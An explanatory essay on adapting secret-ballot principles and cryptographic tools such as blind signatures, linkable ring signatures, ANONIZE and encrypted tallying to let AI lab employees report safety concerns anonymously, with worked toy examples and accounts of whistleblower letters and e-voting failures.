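# Secret Ballots as a Model for Anonymous Safety Reporting by AI Lab Staff

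## What a secret ballot protects and why AI lab staff might need one

A secret ballot is a method of voting in which the total is public but nobody learns how any one person voted. It is tested practice in public elections, and it may also suit safety reporting at companies developing advanced AI. People who work at these companies sometimes conclude that a system is unsafe, and some of them fear dismissal, demotion, exclusion or other retaliation if they speak up. A company could put a safety question to its whole staff, collect the answers in secret, and publish only the number of people who reported a concern, an approach called count-only release. No AI developer appears to run such a system, and using secret ballots for safety concerns is still a proposal.

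An imaginary lab has 2,000 staff, five of whom form the evaluation team, which tests new models for dangerous behaviour. Before a release, the lab asks everyone, "Is the safety evidence good enough to release this model?" A "no" counts as a concern. The 2,000 staff are the eligible group, meaning the people entitled to report, and each can report at most once per question. The tally is the number of concerns, which nobody computes until reporting closes.

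### How the ballot works

Ancient Greeks and Romans voted in secret, but the modern secret ballot dates from 1856, when Australian colonies introduced it. In earlier elections and in other places, each political party could print its own ballot papers, and onlookers could tell from a paper's size and style how its holder meant to vote (Keeler and Smyth, *Secrecy and Verifiability*, 2026). The Australian colonies made all the papers identical, and each voter marked one alone in a booth and dropped it in a box. In the colony of Victoria, the government supplied the papers, and the same law provided for an electoral roll.

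The rules of a secret ballot keep the total accurate and protect voters. The voter roll and the limit of one paper per voter let observers check that nobody votes twice and no outsider votes. Uniform papers and the booth keep the voter safe. Officials also protect voters by waiting until voting ends to count the papers and publish a total. If a running total were on display, anyone who saw it move from 11 to 12 as a particular voter left the booth would know her vote.

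Researchers who design electronic elections distinguish several properties that paper ballots and a booth provide together. The most basic is ballot secrecy. Under Keeler and Smyth's strict definition, nobody learns a person's vote, not even the organisers. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues, 2017) adds the necessary qualification that the announced result may itself reveal votes. A unanimous result reveals everyone's. In the example lab, if management published a separate figure for the evaluation team and it was five concerns out of five, the whole company would know how each of the five had answered, even though the ballot had worked as designed. Ballot secrecy therefore means that nobody can link a person to their answer beyond what the published result implies.

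Receipt-freeness goes further by ensuring that a person cannot prove to anyone else how they answered, even if they want to. If proof were possible, a vote buyer could pay for it and a boss could ask for it. Bernhard and colleagues describe a form of coercion, once common in Sicily, that works on ballots with many choices. The coercer assigns each voter an unusual pattern of choices, then looks for that pattern when officials publish the individual ballots. This would not work with a yes-or-no question, but it could work with a free-text comment box, because a manager could tell someone to include a particular phrase.

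Coercion resistance, the strongest of the privacy properties, means that a person can answer freely even when someone demands proof or orders them to abstain. Ali and Murray (2016), in *An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems*, list three ways a coercer can do damage without learning a vote, which they credit to Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson: stop the person voting, take over her voting credentials, or make her vote at random. The first is the main worry in an office. A manager who expects bad news from the evaluation team can tell its members to skip the survey, and he can enforce this if he can see who took part. A complete defence would also hide who took part. Bernhard and colleagues regard that as hard to combine with proof that only eligible people voted, though some schemes manage both.

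Verifiability means that people can check the result without having to trust the counters. Keeler and Smyth divide it into two checks. A voter can confirm that the system collected her ballot, and anyone can confirm that the outcome matches the ballots collected. Staff at the lab would want both, so that someone could catch the error if 140 people answered "no" and the company announced 14. The easiest way to make a count checkable is to put names on the ballots, but that destroys secrecy, which is easiest to guarantee with a sealed process that nobody can inspect. Keeler and Smyth argue that modern cryptography can provide both secrecy and verifiability.

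### Why the idea comes up at AI labs

Lab staff see the evidence about a new model before anyone outside does, and while a model is unreleased they may be the only people who see it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and some fear executives will put profit first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic replied that it may hold back even if doing so hurts the company.

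Readers cannot tell from a news story whether "many employees" means 3% of the staff or 60%, even when the story draws on as many as two dozen sources. A ballot would record how many people were asked, so readers could work out the percentage.

The best-known request for a protected channel came two years earlier. In May 2024, as Bullock and Arnold recount in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025), news broke that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign sweeping promises not to criticise the company, or else lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that without effective government oversight, staff are among the few people who can hold these companies to account, while confidentiality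 agreements stop them from speaking. Ordinary whistleblower law did not help much, in their view, because it covers illegal acts and many AI risks were not yet regulated. (California's SB 53, a 2025 law, has since extended some protection to lab staff.)

The signers asked companies for four commitments. Three concern agreements that forbid criticism, a culture of open criticism, and retaliation against people who go public after other routes have failed. The other is a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. In return, the signers accepted that staff should try such a process before going to the public, once an adequate one existed.

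"Verifiably" is the hardest requirement to meet. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline". But a caller to a hotline ordinarily has to trust whoever runs it, whereas a verifiable process would let her check the anonymity herself. The signers also wanted a way to deliver the concern itself, not only a count.

The signature list is weak evidence that employees are afraid to speak openly. Seven of the thirteen signers gave their names. Six of the eight former employees signed openly, but only one of the five current employees did, and the other four, all at OpenAI, stayed anonymous. This is what one would expect if signing is riskier for people who still hold the job, though the sample is small and self-selected, and people may withhold their names for reasons other than fear of their employer. Anonymity was still common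 in July 2026, when 267 of the 1,134 signatories to a public statement by lab employees withheld their names, according to the copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). That October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for reasons the two sides dispute, which is unlikely to have eased any fear of speaking openly.

Proposals that come close to a staff ballot are few and informal. In 2024 a researcher launched a public scorecard of AI companies' safety practices, and a commenter wanted it to cover transparency as well. Asked what a company could publish to show that its safety culture was adequate, the commenter said they had no well-formed view but offered a quick list of ideas. The first was that companies run anonymous surveys of employee attitudes about safety and publish the results. The commenter gave this idea one line and did not say who would run the surveys or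 how to keep the answers anonymous.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, has since built an anonymous survey for staff at six leading developers. The survey covers what stops people from speaking up and which channels they know about. It does not compare companies, and it would not show whether a given model is fit for release. Any such project will also face a conflict between protecting privacy and screening out impostors. AIWI promises to collect no metadata, yet it plans to identify impostors partly by monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey.

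*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a forum post from 2026, proposes a more ambitious design. Researchers would pledge to stop work on AI capabilities for some months if enough colleagues at every leading lab did the same. A website would verify names and employers, keep the names confidential unless the condition was met, and publish a tally for each lab under a label such as "Org. A". This is effectively count-only release, but it falls short of a secret ballot because the operator would know who had signed and the tallies would be visible while pledges were still coming in. The post concedes that there is probably no zero-risk way to authenticate a work email address.

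### Where a concern differs from a vote

An election can be settled without knowing why people voted as they did, but a safety concern is valuable mostly for its details. If the example lab publishes a tally of 37, its leaders learn that 37 people doubt the evidence, but not whether the problem is a badly designed test, a test that the team skipped, or general unease about the company's direction. Concerns with little detail are easy to dismiss even when people sign their names. In Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, the journalist Casey Newton complained that the 2024 signers said surprisingly little about what safe development would look like in practice, though he allowed that their confidentiality agreements might explain it. That criticism would apply more strongly to a tally, which gives no details at all.

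A ballot also gives every vote equal weight, even when some voters know far more than others. That equality is the purpose of an election, but in the lab, the five evaluators may be the only people who have read the test results closely. If all five answer "no" and everyone else answers "yes", the tally is 5 out of 2,000, or 0.25%, and a press office could truthfully describe it as near-unanimous confidence. Two hundred "no" votes from vaguely uneasy people in other departments would move the figure forty times as far. A ballot on a safety question measures how widely staff hold a doubt, not whether the doubt is right.

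In an election, people vote on the same day, and being part of a crowd helps protect each voter. An evaluator who reports a flaw whenever she finds it lacks that protection. If she is the only person to open the reporting page that week, anyone who reads the network log can identify her, however well the system encrypts her answer. A lab can restore the protection by asking all staff for concerns at fixed times, such as before each release. Unlike with a hotline, people with no concerns also take part, so taking part is not suspicious. The drawback is that a flaw she finds the day after reporting closes has to wait for the next round or be reported another way.

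Finally, a tally of concerns has no automatic consequence, unlike an election result, which takes effect by law. The lab doesn't have to act on a tally of 37 unless it has said beforehand what number would delay a release, or who must answer for going ahead. A useful answer usually also requires a conversation, which secrecy makes difficult. The head of research cannot ask the person who said "no" which test she distrusts, because the system exists to hide her identity.

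### The employer as opponent

People who design voting systems begin by deciding whom the system must withstand. Bernhard and colleagues assume that any voter, official or piece of equipment could be untrustworthy. For a staff ballot, the main opponent is the employer. Many executives would sincerely like to know what their staff think, but one resentful manager with access to the right records is enough to do harm. Some companies may also be hostile. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, Koch of AIWI said that one AI company, which he would not name, had responded to the group's campaign for openness about whistleblowing systems with a cease-and-desist letter.

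An employer knows far more about its staff than a political party knows about voters. It has a list of staff and the dates they joined or left. It also has the organisation chart, so if a report includes a fact about a team, it can narrow the possible sources to a handful of people. Its device and network logs may show who opened the reporting page and when. Managers remember or can look up who attended which meeting.

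These records are most dangerous in combination. A guess at who submitted a single "no" initially has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being right. If word gets out that the concern rests on a test that only the five-person evaluation team ran, the chance rises to 1 in 5. If only two of the five were in the room when the team discussed that test, it rises to 1 in 2, and the employer has not broken any encryption or seen any ballot. A manager deciding whom to leave off the next project may act on that guess, even though a court would want better evidence.

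The employer also favors only one answer. In a contested election, powerful people support each side, so a voter may have reason to hide either choice. When a lab wants to release a model, "yes" is the safe answer for every employee. If employees can prove how they answered, those who said "yes" have every reason to prove it, and suspicion falls on anyone who cannot. This is a stronger argument for receipt-freeness than the risk of vote-buying, because it applies even if no manager ever asks for proof.

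Staff would also have no polling booth, since they would presumably answer on a screen. Bernhard and colleagues write that if a coercer can watch the voter for the whole voting period, "resistance is futile", and a company laptop with monitoring software comes close to that condition. AIWI sensibly tells respondents to switch to a personal device and a private network, which removes one set of logs. The staff list would remain, because every ballot needs some version of it to establish who belongs to the 2,000.

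## Checking that each report comes from one staff member

A tally of 37 concerns means little unless 37 different employees sent them. If outsiders can take part, or one engineer can respond 30 times, management can rightly dismiss the number. But checking who people are puts secrecy at risk. *An Overview of ANONIZE* (Myers, Pass and colleagues, 2015) explains that asking for usernames breaks a survey's anonymity, but without them one person can submit hundreds of responses.

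A trusted person can get round this by checking the names and then destroying them. The organisers of a staff letter tried it in February 2026, on one of the most sensitive questions an AI lab is likely to face.

### Checking names, then deleting them

The letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", came from employees of Google and OpenAI. The US Department of War wanted permission to use AI models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. Anthropic had refused, and the signers urged their own leaders to refuse too. The signers wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in. *Open letter from employees of Google and OpenAI in support of Anthropic* (Reece, 2026) quotes them as saying this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Much of the letter's purpose was therefore to provide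 a believable count of signers.

Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that the letter had over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, and that about half the signers had withheld their names. Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 signatures by March. The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company, so they had no staff directory to check signatures against.

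According to the letter's website, signers instead proved where they worked with a work email address or a staff badge. Only one organiser saw who the unnamed signers were, and the organisers deleted the identifying details within 24 hours. The organisers also acknowledged on the site that they had mistakenly accepted one false signer and counted two people twice.

Three known errors hardly matter in a letter with roughly 900 signatures. The same number could matter a lot in the example lab, where the five evaluators might be the only people to report a concern. Three bad entries would raise the tally from 5 to 8.

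There were at least two duplicates, but deleting signers' details destroyed the evidence that would reveal any others. Suppose an engineer signs anonymously on Monday and the organiser deletes her details on Tuesday. On Thursday she signs again with the same work address, either because she has forgotten or because she wants to inflate the total. The organiser can see that she is an employee but no longer has the details from her first signature to compare. Even if she signs under her own name the second time, the organiser can't tell that one of the anonymous entries is also hers. Myers and colleagues describe this as a general problem, because a trusted party who removes all identifying information can no longer check whether someone has responded more than once.

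The organisers could have kept the details until signing closed. That would be practical for a week-long staff ballot, but a theft, a hack or a careless email during that week could expose everyone. *ANONIZE* (Hohenberger, Myers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a computer stolen from Cornell University in 2009 that held personal information on more than 45,000 current and former members of the university.

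Keeping a scrambled version of each email address would expose repeat reports, since the same address always produces the same code, but it would not hide reporters from their employer. Anyone with the staff list can scramble all 2,000 addresses the same way in under a second and see which codes match. If a secret key is added to the scrambling, whoever holds the key can still identify reporters. To be safe, the code would have to depend on a secret that only the employee knows, as in the cryptographic schemes described below.

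Checking staff by work email may also reveal to the employer who is taking part, because the messages pass through the employer's servers. A photo of a badge sent from a personal phone avoids this, but it shows the organiser the person's name and face and is easier to fake.

### Checking staff without asking for names

AIWI, whose anonymous survey is open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta, went the other way and asks for no proof of identity. Every question is optional, including which company the respondent works for. It lists four checks in place of names:

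- The route by which someone reached the survey gives a first indication of whether they work where they say.
- Software looks at how they complete and move through the questions.
- Some "trivial" questions ask for details that only people inside these companies should know.
- After collection, AIWI scans for conflicting answers that suggest bad faith, and removes them.

These are sensible ways to catch a casual prankster, and they avoid creating a list like the one the letter's organiser briefly held. They would work less well against a determined impostor. Someone who left a lab last month can answer the insider questions as well as a current employee can, and the clean-up relies on an analyst to judge which odd answers are dishonest.

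More importantly for a count, none of the four checks shows that each person answered only once. A real employee could complete the survey on her phone and again on her home computer, and pass all four checks both times. Lonfils, Pereira and colleagues (2026) write in *CAnonize* that ordinary survey platforms limit repeat answers through accounts, cookies or internet addresses. They give LimeSurvey, the platform AIWI uses, as an example, and object that these methods tie responses to information the operator controls. AIWI says it uses no cookies and tracks no internet addresses, which is better for privacy but gives up the usual defences against duplicates.

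Myers and colleagues note that a whistleblower who proves she belongs to an organisation by revealing something only an employee would know could break her anonymity. AIWI keeps its insider questions trivial, presumably to limit this risk.

AIWI's survey can live with a few duplicates, but a ballot that publishes "37 of 2,000" needs something stricter.

### Signing a token without seeing it

The cryptographer David Chaum found a way to separate the identity check from the answer. He was designing electronic money and wanted a bank to certify a digital coin without later being able to trace who spent it. The technique in Chaum (1983), *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments*, works equally well for ballots.

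The idea is easier to see with paper ballots. A voter puts her ballot into an envelope lined with carbon paper and writes her name on the outside. An official checks the name and signs the envelope, and the carbon copies his signature onto the ballot inside. The voter then moves the ballot to a plain envelope and posts it. The official can recognise his signature when the ballot comes back, but he did not see the ballot when he signed it.

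The digital version replaces the ballot with a token, a random number that lets its holder answer once. The issuer has a public key, which anyone can use to check signatures, and a private key for making them. In this small example, the public key is N = 33 and e = 3, and the private key is d = 7. All the arithmetic is "modulo 33", which means dividing the result of each step by 33 and keeping only the remainder.

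1. An evaluator picks the token 5 and a "blinding factor" of 2, and keeps both to herself.
2. She raises 2 to the power of 3, which gives 8, and multiplies by her token to get 40. The remainder is 7. She sends 7 to the issuer and proves who she is.
3. The issuer checks that she is on the staff list and has not already collected a token, then crosses her off. It signs the 7 by raising it to the power of 7. That gives 823,543, and the remainder is 28.
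4. She divides 28 by her blinding factor, 2, and gets 14.

The 14 is a valid signature on a token that the issuer never saw. If the issuer had signed 5 directly, it would have calculated 5⁷ = 78,125, which also leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 33. The blinding factor can be removed because raising a number to the power of 3 and then to the power of 7 gives the original number, modulo 33. Step 3 therefore turns the blinding factor of 2³ back into 2, which she can divide out.

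When the ballot opens, she sends in the token 5, the signature 14 and her answer, without her name. The collector raises 14 to the power of 3, gets 2,744, and finds a remainder of 5. This matches the token, so the signature is genuine. The collector also checks that nobody has already used token 5. Only employees can get signatures, and each can get only one.

The issuer can't work out from its records who had token 5, because it saw only 7 and 28. A colleague who had picked token 10 and blinding factor 16 would also have sent 7, because 16³ leaves a remainder of 4, and 10 × 4 leaves a remainder of 7. For every usable token, exactly one blinding factor produces 7, so the issuer's record fits them all equally well, however much computing power it has. Somebody who broke the signature scheme could forge tokens and spoil the count, but still couldn't find out from the arithmetic who had answered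 what.

A real system uses numbers hundreds of digits long so that nobody can work out the private key and no two people pick the same token. It also needs a scrambling step that this example leaves out. Without that step, anyone could make up a signature of 2, calculate 2³ = 8, and present 8 as a properly signed token.

Timing can reveal who gave an answer. If the issuer's log shows that an evaluator collected a token at 10:02 and the collector receives a "no" at 10:03, the two times can link the answer to her despite the cryptography. Hohenberger and colleagues say schemes of this type give good anonymity only if people wait a reasonably long time between collecting a token and using it, and that a compulsory wait of, say, a day makes a survey much less convenient. They attribute the low adoption of such techniques to this inconvenience and to the need to authenticate again for each survey.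 They also mention a course-review system at the University of Virginia that could leak the order in which students took part, which someone could then match to the order of the comments.

A lab could deal with much of this by having every employee routinely collect a token weeks before any release. The list of token holders would then match the staff list, so a manager who wanted to keep the evaluation team from voting would learn nothing from it.

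### Recognising a repeat without knowing the person

Other schemes let an employee answer without going back to an issuer for each ballot. One builds on ring signatures. Each employee has a private key and a matching public key, and the lab lists all 2,000 public keys. An employee signs her answer using her private key and everyone's public keys. Anyone can check that one of the 2,000 signed, but can't tell from the signature which one.

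On its own, this keeps outsiders out but doesn't prevent duplicates, since an employee can sign as many answers as she likes. Liu, Wei and Wong (2004), in *Linkable Spontaneous Anonymous Group Signature for Ad Hoc Groups*, solved that with a "linkable" ring signature, which lets anyone tell when two signatures came from the same person, but not who that person is. Their scheme has no group manager, and they used it to build a voting system with no registration phase. The lack of a manager matters in an office because some related schemes, called group signatures, give authorities a way to unmask people who sign twice. *Survey on Remote Electronic Voting* (2017) describes one that splits this power between two authorities, and warns that they might be able to remove a voter's anonymity if they conspired.

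Linkability comes from a tag, a number attached to each signature. *Privacy on the Blockchain* (2016) explains that outsiders can use the tag to recognise a repeat signer without learning who it is. In their survey system, Lonfils and colleagues compute the tag by turning the question into a number and raising it to the power of the person's secret, using modular arithmetic. Suppose that the question about this release becomes 3, an evaluator's secret is 5, and the modulus is 23. Her tag is the remainder when 3⁵ = 243 is divided by 23, which is 13. If she answers again, her tag is still 13, so the collector spots the repeat. At the next release the question becomes 2, and her tag is the remainder when 2⁵ = 32 is divided by 23, which is 9. With numbers of realistic size, nobody could feasibly work out her secret from a tag, or tell that the tags from the two releases belong to the same person.

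The tag should depend only on the question and the person's secret. *Privacy on the Blockchain* describes unique ring signatures, which can be linked only when the signer, the message and the ring are all the same. Under that scheme, an employee who sent "no" and then "yes" would have signed two different messages, and the collector would count both. Adding a new employee's key to the ring during the ballot would also give everyone a fresh tag and a second chance to answer. *Preventing Attacks on Anonymous Data Collection* (2018) identifies a similar flaw in a related system: if the group's key changes during a survey, a person can respond twice and still appear honest. The lab should also freeze the list of keys until the ballot closes.

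A tag that never changed would catch every duplicate, but it would also link an employee's answers across years of releases, so a manager who identified her once would have all of those answers.

ANONIZE, the survey system that Hohenberger and colleagues published in 2014, combines a tag of this kind with a formal check of who is eligible. A registration authority enrols people, and a survey authority runs each survey.

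1. Each employee registers once. Her device creates a secret number and sends the registration authority a sealed version of it, called a commitment. The authority confirms her identity, checks that she has not registered before, and signs her name together with the sealed number. It never sees the number itself.
2. To open a ballot, the survey authority publishes the list of people who may answer, with its own signature beside each name. It needs no contact with them.
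3. To answer, the employee's device calculates a one-time tag from her secret number and the ballot's identifier. It sends the tag, her answer and a "zero-knowledge proof", which convinces the survey authority that certain statements are true and reveals nothing else.

The proof in step 3 shows that the sender has registered, is on the list for this ballot, and calculated the tag correctly. The proof is also tied to her answer, so nobody can intercept her message and change a "no" to a "yes". If a tag appears twice, the survey authority can keep only the later answer, which lets people change their answers before the deadline.

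Employees don't have to collect anything before each ballot, so nobody can match a collection time with an answer. Hohenberger and colleagues prove, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, that the two authorities cannot link a person to her answer even if both are corrupt and work together. This is a much stronger promise than the letter's organisers could make, because their signers had to trust one person for up to 24 hours.

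The computation takes little time for a company of 2,000. On a 2009 iMac, an employee's device needed about 0.09 seconds to prepare an answer, and the survey authority needed about 0.12 seconds to check it. Checking answers from the whole staff would take about four minutes, or about 75 minutes with the most cautious security settings. Lonfils and colleagues have since designed a more efficient successor, CAnonize, in which the device and the authority each need less than a tenth of a second.

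Universities have also used ANONIZE to run class surveys, and the web browser Brave used it in a system for paying content creators. Brave later switched to other tools, partly because of the computing load and partly because it needed different features. Myers and colleagues suggest whistleblowing as an example of what ANONIZE could be used for, but they report no trial. In their example, an ombudsman publishes a signed list of all employees and accepts memos from anyone on it.

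Lonfils and colleagues point out that the protocol does not hide internet addresses or when an answer arrives, so people would need a separate tool such as Tor, which routes traffic through several relays. Their security proof also doesn't cover a dishonest organiser who reuses a ballot's identifier. In the example lab, management could run the release ballot for all 2,000 staff and then a "follow-up" for the evaluation team under the same identifier. The five tags in the follow-up would match five tags in the main ballot and reveal how the team had voted. ANONIZE requires the user's software to stop if she has already answered a survey with that identifier. This works only if the employer can't tamper with the software, and the lab would have to weigh it against letting people change their answers.

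The employee's secret number also creates a risk. Anyone who obtains it can recalculate her tag and look for it among the stored answers, and she could reveal it herself to prove that she said "yes". ANONIZE is therefore not receipt-free, at least towards anyone who can see the individual answers. *Survey on Remote Electronic Voting* notes that in signature schemes of this sort, a coercer can also take over a voter's credentials. Myers and colleagues propose creating each employee's credential when she joins and tying it to her system account. That is convenient, but in a lab it would be wiser to keep the secret on a personal phone that the IT department can't access.

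### Who issues the credentials

All of these schemes assume that someone can establish who works at the lab. The employer has the best list of staff, but also the strongest reason to manipulate it.

Lonfils and colleagues state that employees' answers stay secret even if the registration authority is dishonest. The guarantee of one answer per person, however, holds only if the authority is honest, because a dishonest one could enrol people who don't exist and answer on their behalf. A lab that ran its own registration could therefore promise its staff anonymity and still be unable to convince outsiders that the count was right.

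Inventing staff would do little to hide concerns. If the lab added 200 fictitious employees who all answered "yes", a tally of 37 would stay the same, and the rate would fall only from 1.85% to 1.68%. The danger to individuals is greater. If the lab ran a ballot for 40 contractors and had invented 39 of them, it would know those 39 answers and could work out the real person's answer from the total. ANONIZE lets anyone check who is on the list, to stop a survey from targeting a particular user in this kind of way. But the check only helps people who can recognise a false name, and nobody knows all 2,000 of their colleagues.

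A lab might be more tempted to leave people out. If it classed the five evaluators as contractors and limited the ballot to permanent staff, it could remove the five best-informed answers without tampering with the cryptography. Publishing the list of eligible voters makes this fairly easy to catch, because each evaluator can check for her own name and complain if it is missing, without saying how she would have voted. The lab should also have to decide who counts as staff before anyone knows which release the ballot will concern.

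The employer could also register in an employee's place. If registration depends on a link sent to a work email address, whoever runs the mail server can open it first. An employee who later tried to register would find her name already taken, but one who never tried might never find out.

An outside issuer, such as a nonprofit or an audit firm, would remove some of these temptations but introduce others. A lab could reasonably worry that an issuer hostile to the company would invent employees with concerns. This would be effective, because 200 false concerns would raise a tally of 37 to 237. The outside issuer would also need a staff list, which it would probably have to get from the employer.

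The issuer could test that list without taking over the personnel department. Employees could check their own names and those of their immediate team. To check the other names, the issuer could pick some at random and ask to meet those people. If a list of 2,100 names contained 100 invented ones, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The issuer would have to sample from the whole list, not only from people who had voted, so that nobody could infer anything about a person's answer from their being chosen.

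In ANONIZE, a valid answer needs a signature from each of two authorities, which suggests a further safeguard. The lab could act as survey authority and publish the list, while an outside body registered people after checking their identity in person. Neither could then add a fake participant unless the other cooperated or was fooled, because the outside body would refuse to register someone it had never met, and anyone it invented would be missing from the lab's list. Either could still exclude a real employee, but that employee would know she had been excluded.

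## Counting reports without reading them

The credentials described above let a collector read every answer without knowing who sent it. A lab could instead have staff answer under their own names, but in a form that nobody can read, and reveal only the total. Checking eligibility is then easy, because each of the 2,000 staff signs in. The main drawback is that the sign-in list shows who took part.

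### The survey firm that sees every answer

The plain way to get a secret count is to hire a survey firm. It sends each employee a personal link, stores the answers and gives the lab one number. For this to be safe, a good deal has to go right:

- The firm has to count correctly, since neither staff nor management can check its figure.
- It has to refuse if the lab, which pays its bill, asks who said "no".
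- None of its employees can look up an answer out of curiosity or as a favour.
- It has to keep hackers out, and delete the answers before a court can order it to hand them over.
- The lab's mail system, which carried the personal links, must not be able to use them to reopen anyone's response.

A reputable firm may well manage all this, and that is good enough for most staff surveys. But an evaluator who reports doubts about the safety evidence for a major release could lose her job if the firm breaks its word, and she can't check whether it has. Keeler and Smyth make the same point about elections: anyone able to count ballots one at a time can read them, so voters have to trust that person. Encrypted counting reduces the trust needed but doesn't eliminate it.

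### Adding answers while they are encrypted

The usual method is a variant of ElGamal encryption. It has two public numbers, g and h, and a secret key x, with h equal to g raised to the power x. An answer v is 1 for a concern and 0 for no concern. The employee's device picks a fresh random number r and turns her answer into a pair of numbers, the ciphertext:

(g^r, g^v · h^r)

Suppose g is 2 and the secret key is 3, so h is 2³ = 8. As in the earlier examples, the arithmetic keeps only remainders, this time after dividing by 23. Three employees answer:

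| Employee | Answer v | Random r | First number, 2^r | Second number, 2^v · 8^r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| Second | 0 | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| Third | 1 | 6 | 18 | 3 |

To add up the answers, anyone can multiply the ciphertexts together.

1. The first numbers give 4 × 16 × 18 = 1,152, which leaves a remainder of 2.
2. The second numbers give 13 × 2 × 3 = 78, which leaves 9. The combined ciphertext is (2, 9).
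3. The key holder raises the 2 to the power of the secret key, 3, and gets 8.
4. She divides 9 by 8. In this arithmetic the result is 4, because 4 × 8 = 32, which leaves 9.
5. Since 4 is 2², the tally is 2.

This works because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents. The three answers add up in the exponent of 2, and so do the three random numbers, which step 4 cancels out. The key holder learns 2 to the power of the tally and has to work out the tally by trying the possibilities. With 2,000 staff there are only 2,001 of them. (The toy version can't count past ten, because powers of 2 start repeating after eleven steps, but the much larger numbers in a real system can.)

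Without the random numbers, every "no" would have the same ciphertext, and a manager could encrypt a "no" himself and look for matches. With them, the first and third employees' ciphertexts, (4, 13) and (18, 3), look unrelated even though both employees reported a concern.

### Proving that an answer is 0 or 1

If nobody can read the answers, nobody would notice a false one. An engineer who wanted to stop the release could encrypt 50 and add 50 concerns to the tally, and one who wanted it to go ahead could encrypt −37 and cancel 37 real concerns.

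Each ballot therefore comes with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it contains either 0 or 1 without revealing which. The employee's device has to answer for two statements, "this is a 0" and "this is a 1", although only one is true. To do so, it responds to a challenge, a number it can't predict. The device may divide the challenge between the two statements however it likes, and anyone who knows part of a challenge in advance can fake an answer to that part.

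Suppose the employee has encrypted a 1. Her device sets aside 4 for the false statement and prepares a fake answer to it. The challenge then turns out to be 9, which leaves 5 for the true statement. The device could not have prepared for the 5, but it can answer honestly because it knows r. Both answers pass, and an observer can't tell which one is fake. If she had encrypted 50, both statements would be false, and her device could prepare a fake answer for only one.

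In practice, the device calculates the challenge from the ballot by a fixed scrambling rule, so nobody has to send it. In version 3.1.4 of Helios, a voting system described below, the rule left out the ciphertext. Keeler and Smyth explain that a dishonest organiser could exploit this omission to announce a false result that still passed every check.

A valid ballot can also be a copy of someone else's. Suppose the lab polls its five evaluators separately, and two of them are helping a manager find out how a third, Ana, answered. They copy her ciphertext and submit it as their own. Her answer now counts three times, while the other two evaluators can add at most 2 to the tally of "no" answers. A tally of 3 or more means Ana said "no", and 2 or less means she said "yes", even though nobody decrypted her ballot. The remedy is to reject repeated ciphertexts.

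### Splitting the key

Whoever holds the secret key can decrypt each answer as easily as the total. The key here is 3, and the first employee's ciphertext is (4, 13). In this arithmetic, 4³ is 18, and 13 divided by 18 is 2, or 2¹, so she reported a concern. A lab that kept the key could read each employee's answer, as the survey firm could.

The solution is to divide the key among several trustees. For example, three trustees could hold the shares 5, 7 and 2. These add up to 14, which works like 3 because powers of 2 repeat every eleven steps. To open the total (2, 9), each trustee raises the 2 to the power of her share. They get 9, 13 and 4, whose product leaves a remainder of 8, the same number as in step 3 above. The trustees have decrypted the total without anyone putting the key together. They can also create their shares separately at the start, so the whole key never exists in one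 place.

This version requires every trustee to take part, which protects secrecy well but makes the result easy to lose. In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the professional society of the people who invent these systems, ran its board election on Helios with three trustees. One of them irretrievably lost his private key, so nobody could open the tally, according to *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. IACR (2025) reran the election from 21 November to 20 December.

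The Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt had similar trouble in a national vote on 8 March 2026. According to Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026), 2,048 electronic votes went uncounted because all the keys to the electronic ballot box failed. *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026) quotes an official statement that traced the problem to a portable storage device holding a key needed for decryption. The encrypted votes were unaffected. Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation after finding signs of possible electoral fraud, and the canton suspended its online voting trial until the end of the year.

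If every trustee has to take part in the count, a lab trustee who expects an embarrassing tally could prevent it by deliberately losing their key. The usual solution is a threshold, where any three of five trustees, for example, can open the total but two cannot. IACR has since moved to two out of three. A threshold protects against lost keys but weakens secrecy, because three of the five trustees could conspire to open every answer in the ballot.

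Trustees can prove that they decrypted the total correctly, but they can't prove that they didn't also decrypt an individual ballot, so doing this could go unnoticed. The choice of trustees therefore matters as much as the mathematics. If decryption requires three of five trustees, and the lab's management appoints two, staff elect two and an outside auditor is the fifth, neither management's trustees nor the staff's can read an answer without help from at least one other trustee.

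Another risk is that quantum computers or a mathematical breakthrough could eventually break the encryption on today's ballots, as Keeler and Smyth warn. Chaum's blind signatures don't have this weakness. A list of names beside encrypted answers is riskier, because an evaluator who says "no" at 28 may still be looking for jobs in the same industry at 45. The lab could show the ciphertexts only to auditors and delete them afterwards, but then staff would have to trust the auditors' count.

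### Shuffling instead of adding

Adding up encrypted answers works for a yes-or-no question, but not for a ranking of risks or a written comment. For those, a voting system can use a mix network (mixnet), a chain of servers that shuffle the encrypted answers before anyone decrypts them.

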